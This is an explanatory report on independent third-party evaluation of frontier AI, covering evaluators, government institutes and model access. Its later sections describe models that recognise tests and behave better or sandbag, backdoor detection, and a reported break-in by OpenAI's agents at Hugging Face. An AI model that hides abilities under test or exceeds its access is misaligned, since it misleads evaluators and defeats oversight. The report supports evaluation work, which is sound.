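# Independent third-party evaluation of AI outside government safety institutes

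## What third-party AI evaluation is and who does it

Third-party AI evaluation is the assessment of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by someone other than that company or its customers. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and sell access to them. Developers test their own models and report the results in system cards, and government institutes test some of them too. The other evaluators are non-profit groups, university teams and commercial firms. The field is young. The American non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) lists its own assessments in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and the earliest dates from March 2023.

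A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Developers concede at least part of this. OpenAI, for example, describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that even when outsiders are brought in, developers still largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public may read and how to interpret the results. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have a stake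 in the matter, but developers' own documents support much of their list.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely. The most careful definitions are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as giving a model a set of programming tasks and counting how many it completes. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true. METR did this when it read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and told the public whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. "Assessment" covers both evaluation and verification.

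An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and technology by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a set standard. For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues also require deep and secure access to non-public information. They conclude that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist", but in the same paper they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They say verification is rare partly because developers' safety claims are often too vague to check.

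### First, second and third parties

Evaluations are also commonly classified by who does them: the developer's own staff (first-party), outsiders the developer engages (second-party), or people with no such tie to the developer (third-party). Microsoft's internal red team, a group that attacks the company's AI systems to find their failings, is first-party. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which recruits outside experts to do the same for OpenAI, is second-party. METR's February 2025 test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is fully third-party because the developer had no part in it.

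Much of the best-known work falls between second-party and third-party evaluation. METR lists fifteen assessments up to September 2026. It marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three, all of Chinese models, as having "no company involvement". METR takes no payment for any of them, but it accepts access and free model use from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. People usually classify evaluations by the evaluator's affiliation, so they call this work third-party. The label is useful as long as readers don't take it to mean "independent".

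*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independence as the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power and access. It adds two practical conditions. The evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. A group that can publish freely may still fail the second condition if its computing credits run out.

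Developers also want different things from outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three functions. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. It may test the same safety claim with its own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or it may supplement the developer's staff, for instance when biologists design a test that the company lacks the expertise to create. Supplementation is useful, but by the Forum's own account it adds expertise and capacity more than it judges the developer's claims. A reader who sees "third-party assessment" in a system card should therefore ask which of the three took place.

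### What an evaluator can examine

The simplest thing to evaluate is the model itself, the trained network that turns an input into an output. An evaluator can also examine a product built on the model, such as a coding assistant, which adds instructions, tools and safeguards, or a deployment, which is one organisation's use of a product for a particular purpose. Finally, an evaluator can examine the company: how it guards its models against theft, how it supervises the AI agents its own staff use, and who can stop a release.

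Results do not carry over well from one of these to another. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model may draft emails for one firm and screen job applicants for another, and that perhaps only the second use warrants an outside check. In their view, a finding should apply to a stated version, setting and group of users, and should lapse when any of these changes. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with evaluating companies, which can cause harm even with models they never release. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation.

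In practice, evaluators mostly examine models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that evaluators typically test model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. One good reason to start with models is that an improvement to a frontier model reaches every product built on it. Kalkar and colleagues reply that this leaves everyday harms in areas such as hiring and education without much scrutiny. The two positions overlap, since even Brundage and colleagues call for checks on particular deployments as well. They add that an audit of a firm using a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

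### The government institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The institute has named three priorities for its tests: misuse, above all in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society, such as the manipulation of beliefs; and AI systems' ability to act on their own. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and has considerably fewer resources. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits this work with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

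An international network of such bodies has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues found that members contributed unequally to these. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and the UK led the testing. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows Kenya running a model.

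The network also tries to help evaluators outside government. Its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), addresses third-party evaluators directly. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance, and what records to keep. This help matters because few observers expect the institutes to do all the testing themselves.

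### The evaluators outside government

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes.

The best-known groups look for particular dangers. METR measures how long and how independently a model can work, and whether it might escape its developer's control. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models, such as hiding their aims from testers. SecureBio examines whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Transluce studies models' internal workings and builds software for analysing what AI agents have done. METR and Apollo are tiny compared with the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues report that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20.

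Capability testers assess more broadly how good models are, putting many developers' models through the same tests. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, and Artificial Analysis, a company, both publish such comparisons. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the preferences of users who compare their answers. These scores matter commercially because, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, buyers can seldom check a model's abilities themselves. This influence also gives developers a reason to train towards well-known tests, which can make the scores less reliable. One remedy is to keep the tests secret. In a computer simulation by Dave and colleagues, secrecy brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They offer this only as a hypothesis about real markets.

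Other organisations mainly write rules or argue for them. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, as a network of evaluators who set standards for their own work. Its founding members include METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, such as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. AVERI argues for audits of whole companies. Fathom, another non-profit, promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state would license to check AI systems against set criteria. The people who write the standards will often work under them, so they bring practical knowledge but also have an interest in the result.

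Academics contribute many of the public tests. Stanford's HELM compares language models on several measures, and Princeton's HAL evaluates AI agents. University teams elsewhere often have less control over their work. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects focused on Africa and found that African researchers often supplied the data, languages and tasks, while institutions abroad controlled the computing resources and the overall framework.

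Commercial assurance firms are the newest group to evaluate frontier AI, though some, such as UL Solutions, have long tested the safety of other products. Accenture agreed in 2026 to build an evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic. Smaller firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test a model's safeguards by attacking them. Some leading developers already undergo routine conventional computer-security audits, but Brundage and colleagues consider outside checks on AI-specific problems, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, far less developed.

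### One engagement, from invitation to publication

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how an ordinary engagement runs.

A third-party evaluation begins when the developer invites an assessor, and the developer controls nearly all of this step. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In a voluntary engagement, the developer also decides when that is. The two parties then sign a contract. METR (2026), for example, worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that such contracts are almost always private deals between two parties, and that regulators and the public usually don't see the terms.

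The developer then decides what to hand over. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model through an API, along with a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the model with its coding tools and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. Most outsiders get less access than this, though OpenAI employees can see a good deal more.

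The evaluator has the most freedom during the testing itself. METR used its own software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It reported that the figure depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the runs, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to make those choices. The developer can still disrupt the work unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change halfway through an evaluation.

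The draft then goes back to the company. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required "review and approval" of it. The best evidence of how much this review changes comes from an earlier case, METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote afterwards that the cuts covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the word of one party to the agreement, and a reader cannot compare the two versions. An approval right may also influence what an evaluator writes in the first draft, which a list of cuts would not reveal.

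After approval, the evaluator publishes its findings, and the developer may describe the work in its system card. Some cards name the evaluators, and others mention them only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, often does not name its outside testers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests. In a later summary of it, OpenAI asks assessors to disclose the system they tested, the tools it had, their methods and resources, and how they checked the results. The summary does not mention disclosing who had to approve the text. The developer also decides whether the findings change the release, unless a law or contract specifies otherwise.

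## Why government institutes are not thought enough

A government institute has no model to sell, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in AI testing. It can work with the intelligence services, and its government can pass laws. Many supporters of the institutes still want other evaluators too. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, set out four principles to take to the G20 group of large economies. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", as the MP Liam Byrne records in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Most of the reasons for wanting such experts apply much more to the American centre than to the British institute.

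### Budgets, staff and agreements in late 2026

CAISI, the American centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

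The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or sixteen years of CAISI's present funding. The Treasury didn't say what period the money covers, so it's unclear how much it adds to each year's budget.

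A common worry about state testing is that governments can't pay enough to attract good researchers. The UK institute did recruit from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, according to an August 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that early political support, funding and freedom to operate also mattered. Bradley is now founding an AI company, so keeping such people may be harder than hiring them. Still, the institute is larger than METR or Apollo Research. Staff shortages are a good reason to worry about CAISI, but in Britain they are a bigger problem for the private evaluators.

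The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their models before release, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. In the United States, leading developers agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the centre. An executive order of June 2026 added a second, classified process. National security officials set a threshold for hacking ability, and the government asks participating developers for access to any model that meets the threshold, for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive the model.

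### Voluntary access

None of these arrangements requires a developer to hand over a model. The UK institute cannot impose decisions on companies either, as CEPA acknowledges in an otherwise admiring article. In September 2026 Trump asked American developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

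Voluntary access has produced useful work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States that could assess its safety. But Anthropic could have refused to give the institute access.

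Government institutes' reliance on voluntary access does not seem to be an argument for private evaluators, who also depend on invitations and have no legislature behind them. If voluntary access is the problem, the natural remedy is a law that compels access, which could serve a government institute just as well.

### Narrow remits and everyday harms

Critics also say that the institutes focus mainly on national security. They are partly right. The British institute's change of name suggests this focus, and the American order of June 2026 concerns only hacking. CEPA concedes that the UK institute does not cover every threat and says this is why specialists such as METR and Apollo have emerged.

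However, the institutes' work is broader than the word "security" suggests. The AI Security Institute's featured work includes a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. The international network's July 2025 exercise tested whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information, both everyday harms.

There is much less evidence that the institutes test the systems that screen job applicants or mark schoolwork. To do so, they would have to examine whole products in realistic settings. UK AISI notes that Singapore's institute has published advice on how to do that. France's institute has published advice on what to prioritise when money, time and expertise are short. It recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking what result would change that decision. An institute that follows this advice will probably keep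 testing for the severe dangers that worry its ministers.

METR, Apollo and SecureBio specialise in severe dangers, as government institutes do, so more organisations like them would do little about most everyday harms. This gap is a better argument for supporting universities, local groups and the regulators that already oversee employment, medicine and education.

### Changes of government

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, head of the centre's parent agency, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the industry.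 Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. The arrangement is too new to test either prediction.

Intelligence officials have also gained influence. In October a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, received 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still choose a compliant director.

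The British institute is formally just as exposed to politics, because it is a directorate of a government department and ministers could reorganise it, but it has survived a change of party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited Sunak for this, and Burnham's government increased the institute's funding. Political disruption is a real risk for any institute, but the American experience does not show that it is inevitable.

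In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent federal agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which gives the agency's expertise less weight. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies Congress had tried to protect from presidential pressure.

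These rulings probably change little for CAISI. It sits inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss, and it does not write binding rules for a court to review. The rulings matter more for any future independent AI regulator, which would now have weaker protection than its designers might have hoped. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that assigns private auditors to developers, but it would itself need protection from the White House.

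### Results the public cannot see

CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. The classified process is even less open. Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order contains no public definition of the models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

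Liu proposes bringing in research centres that the federal government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would provide a second opinion on secret work, which few private evaluators could do at present, but they would still depend on the government for their income.

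The UK institute is much more open. It shares its methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform, and it published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic's decision not to release the model. On 29 November 2026 it warned the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the letter also said current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The prime minister's office published the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) the next day. The government deserves credit for this, but the prime minister, not the institute, chose to publish it.

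Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. By that standard, the UK institute does fairly well, but CAISI's silence is hard to justify.

Private evaluators avoid official secrecy, but they may have to accept a developer's secrecy instead. When Burnham presented his principles, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published account of how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

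### What the California report claims for third parties

The best-known general case for outside evaluators is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested. The report claims that third parties have three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any developer employs or contracts. They come from a wider range of places, institutions and disciplines, so they notice problems that developers miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the companies. As a cautionary example, the report cites the energy industry, which understood more about its effect on the climate than it told policymakers. The report argues that outside assessors could have supplied the missing evidence.

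All three comparisons are with developers' own staff and contractors, so they do not automatically apply to government institutes, which can also be free of commercial ties. Having thousands of volunteers is an advantage, but a smaller one than it sounds, because they mostly see only what the public sees.

Governments are not always independent of developers. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. This is not improper, since the lab's job is to detect biological threats, but a state body that relies on free access has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider, just as a non-profit would.

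Of the three arguments for third-party evaluation, diversity is the strongest when the alternative is a government institute. A few institutes in rich countries cannot know how AI systems fail in every language and society. Bommasani and colleagues still see a role for the institutes, and suggest that American states use the technical expertise of federal ones for standardised tests. That advice looks riskier now than it did in June 2025.

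### Who controls the testing

Taking part in an evaluation may not give an organisation much say over it. Adan and colleagues studied this problem in African projects and in the joint exercises of the government institutes. They call their framework PAAI, after its four parts:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computing, data, funding and models?
- Access: on what terms do others provide these resources, and for how long?
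- Adequacy: is the evaluation rigorous enough, and does it fit the place it is meant to describe?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone's approval?

Researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 candidates closely and kept twelve. Three researchers coded each one separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

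| Project | What it did | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Kenya's institute analysed answers in Kiswahili | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Joint test of AI agents | Kenya's institute wrote fraud and phishing tasks | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech medical study | Tested models for cultural bias about herbal remedies | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
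| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested an image model on scans from five African countries | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Translated two English benchmarks into six languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tasks into 17 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
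| Qhala's HealthBench critique | Criticised an OpenAI medical benchmark | Africans | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | Africans | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Built and tested a small language model | Africans | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Trained and tested speech recognition | Africans | Africans | High |
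| SAfriSenti | Analysed the sentiment of tweets in five languages | Africans | Africans | High |

No team that controlled only the design was more than partially independent. The two highly independent teams also controlled their resources, at low cost. Sunbird needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant covered, and SAfriSenti used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both worked on models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither needed anything from a frontier developer. The Uhura team, by contrast, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for that company. We therefore cannot learn much from the high scores about whether a small group could examine a frontier model independently.

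A shortage of money might explain the African results, so Adan and colleagues also coded what each member of the international network did in its three joint exercises, where most participants are rich. This gave 29 records, ten from each of the first two exercises and nine from the third, which the United States did not join. The November 2024 report on the pilot exercise lists only the leaders (the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore), so the roles of the other seven members are unknown.

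The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Singapore and the UK did so in all three exercises. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the third. Japan helped lead the second. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so income cannot fully explain which institutes ran models.

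Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Singapore ran two models on its own platform, and Kenyan researchers annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Both models had openly available weights, so Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission to run them. For the July exercise, Kenyan researchers also wrote ten tasks, which the lead institute ran and scored with its own tools. Kenya was one of four institutes besides the leaders that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

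This division of labour may have affected the quality of the results. In the July exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff could spot errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scorer, and the network had no Indian institute to spot errors in Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues say they cannot show that the arrangement caused the errors.

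Their main finding is that existing arrangements let more people take part in evaluation without giving them much authority over it. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint exercise, with several years of funding. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power.

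The study relies on published documents, which may cover the leaders more fully than the other participants, and a missing record does not prove that an institute ran no tests. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen its role. The terms on which companies gave access are mostly private. The twelve projects are those with enough public documentation, so they cannot represent African evaluation as a whole. The link between resources and independence is also partly true by definition, as the study acknowledges, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that a government institute can contribute and publish without being able to test a model alone.

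### The case for relying on the state

Unlike private evaluators, a state can compel disclosure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to tell European and national authorities, among other things, how they reduce risks. The British and American institutes lack such powers today, but Parliament and Congress could grant them.

Governments also know things about threats that companies and non-profits don't. CEPA gives this as a main reason for national institutes to test AI. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires knowing what attackers already have and where they get stuck, and much of that is classified. According to Bradley, the UK institute benefits from Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence network. A private group could hire former officials, but it couldn't count on getting current intelligence.

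Elected politicians are also accountable for a state body. Members of Parliament questioned Burnham about the institute's warning, and members of Congress have questioned CAISI's silence. A non-profit evaluator answers mainly to its board and funders, whom voters cannot remove. Car safety is a model of what public testing can achieve. A US agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

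Finally, many private testers might produce conflicting standards, and a developer could then quote whichever result suited it. This is a fair concern, but it applies to governments too. CEPA warns of a confusing patchwork of government efforts, with Japan, the EU, the United States and the United Nations all pursuing separate projects. (Its author holds a Google policy fellowship, and Google would benefit from fewer overlapping tests.) Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. Shared methods would help both private and government evaluators, and the institutes' network has begun to write them.

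### Replacing the institutes or adding to them

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to abolish the institutes. Garcia and Siegel Singh come closest to arguing for a replacement. They want private auditors to do work that a federal agency might have done, but under government supervision. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The arguments for replacing government institutes are mostly about political control and secrecy. They are strong in the United States at the moment, but could weaken under a different administration or if CAISI started publishing again. The arguments for adding independent evaluators alongside the institutes would still hold after such improvements, because even a well-funded and open institute would miss some things, and it would be useful for someone else to repeat its tests. Adan and colleagues add that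 evaluators need to understand the places where people use these systems. But their study also suggests that funding more participants will achieve little if the same few organisations continue to control the models and computers.

For the most dangerous capabilities, replacing government institutes with private evaluators looks unpromising even in the United States. A private group that took over CAISI's work would need security clearances to learn about the threats and, unless Congress passed a law, the developer's permission to test the model.

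## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Outside evaluators' access to models varies widely. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR relied mainly on this information from the company, supplemented by its own tests. Many outside evaluators get less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, told EU officials in April that external evaluators can typically only query a model through an API and cannot examine its internals.

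Evaluators can check some safety claims with only a few hundred prompts, but other claims are about things that prompting cannot reveal.

### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and usually permission to train the model further. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything inside the model.

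An evaluator needs only a model's outputs to check a claim such as "the model we are about to launch refuses requests for nerve-agent recipes". An evaluator who has to wait for the public release can run the same test, but too late to influence the launch. The limits on ordinary accounts may also prevent them from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

A model's refusals show little about what it can do. Suppose a developer claims that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon even if they got past its safeguards. To check this, an evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. The developer must also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. Otherwise a model that can't help build a weapon will get the same score as one that can but has good safeguards. The evaluator also needs the version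 with safeguards, to test how well they work.

Reasoning traces help evaluators explain why a model failed a test. If a developer claims that its model failed a hacking test because the task was too hard, evaluators cannot confirm this from the score alone. The model might instead have refused indirectly, misread the instructions or held back on purpose. Its written reasoning will often show which of these happened, though a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

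Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. If an evaluator samples 1,000 answers and none is dangerous, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of clean samples. To support a claim that the model gives a certain answer less than once in a million times, they would need about three million clean samples. Log-probabilities let the evaluator calculate the chance of an exact answer without any sampling. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But a dangerous answer can be worded in countless ways, and the evaluator still has to think of the right wordings.

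Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, can check the claim that its safety training is hard to undo. This check matters most when customers can also fine-tune the model or can download it.

White-box access is most useful for checking claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model has no backdoor (a secret trigger that changes its behaviour). Evaluators cannot try every possible trigger, but with full access they can study the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and alter them to bring out behaviour that prompts would miss. This is a much better way to search for backdoors than prompting alone, though it cannot prove that none exists.

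The evidence for white-box methods comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. That may be changing, as in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

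### Access to data, documents and staff

Testing a model is a poor way to check claims about what its developer did, such as "We removed material on dangerous pathogens before training." To support that claim, a developer can give an evaluator a list of excluded topics, an estimate of how much the filters missed, or a controlled way to search the data. Only the search lets the evaluator check the claim without largely taking the developer's word for it. As of January, no frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than an outline of its training data.

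Evaluators need internal documents to check that a company's own tests found nothing worse than it has published. The simplest substitute is a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Documents can reveal much more, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

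The public wording was not false, but only readers of the private version could see how close the judgment was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Interviews with staff can test a claim such as "our safety team can stop a release". A written policy may give the team that power, but staff know whether anyone has ever used it and what happened next. Interviews work best alongside release checklists and records of past disputes, because employees may forget details or hold back out of loyalty or fear of their managers.

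One kind of access does not replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has the entire training dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Tests are often artificial. For example, a test might invent a company and leave an incriminating email where the model is bound to find it. A model that notices may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the evaluator sees the same outputs that a safe or incapable model would produce. For this reason, Apollo found Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests hard to interpret.

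The problem weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that lies to its user in a test is at least capable of lying, although it may have treated the scenario as a game.

If a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, an evaluator can read it in the reasoning trace. If it doesn't, an evaluator with white-box access can train a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of the suspicion in the network's activity. The evaluator can then suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves worse. Neither step is conclusive, because the probe may have picked up something else and the suppression may disturb other abilities. But an evaluator who sees only outputs can do little except make the tests more realistic.

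Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among three weaknesses of testing only the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale. The other two are that a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

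### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. It allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not list what an evaluator should receive in each case, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match:

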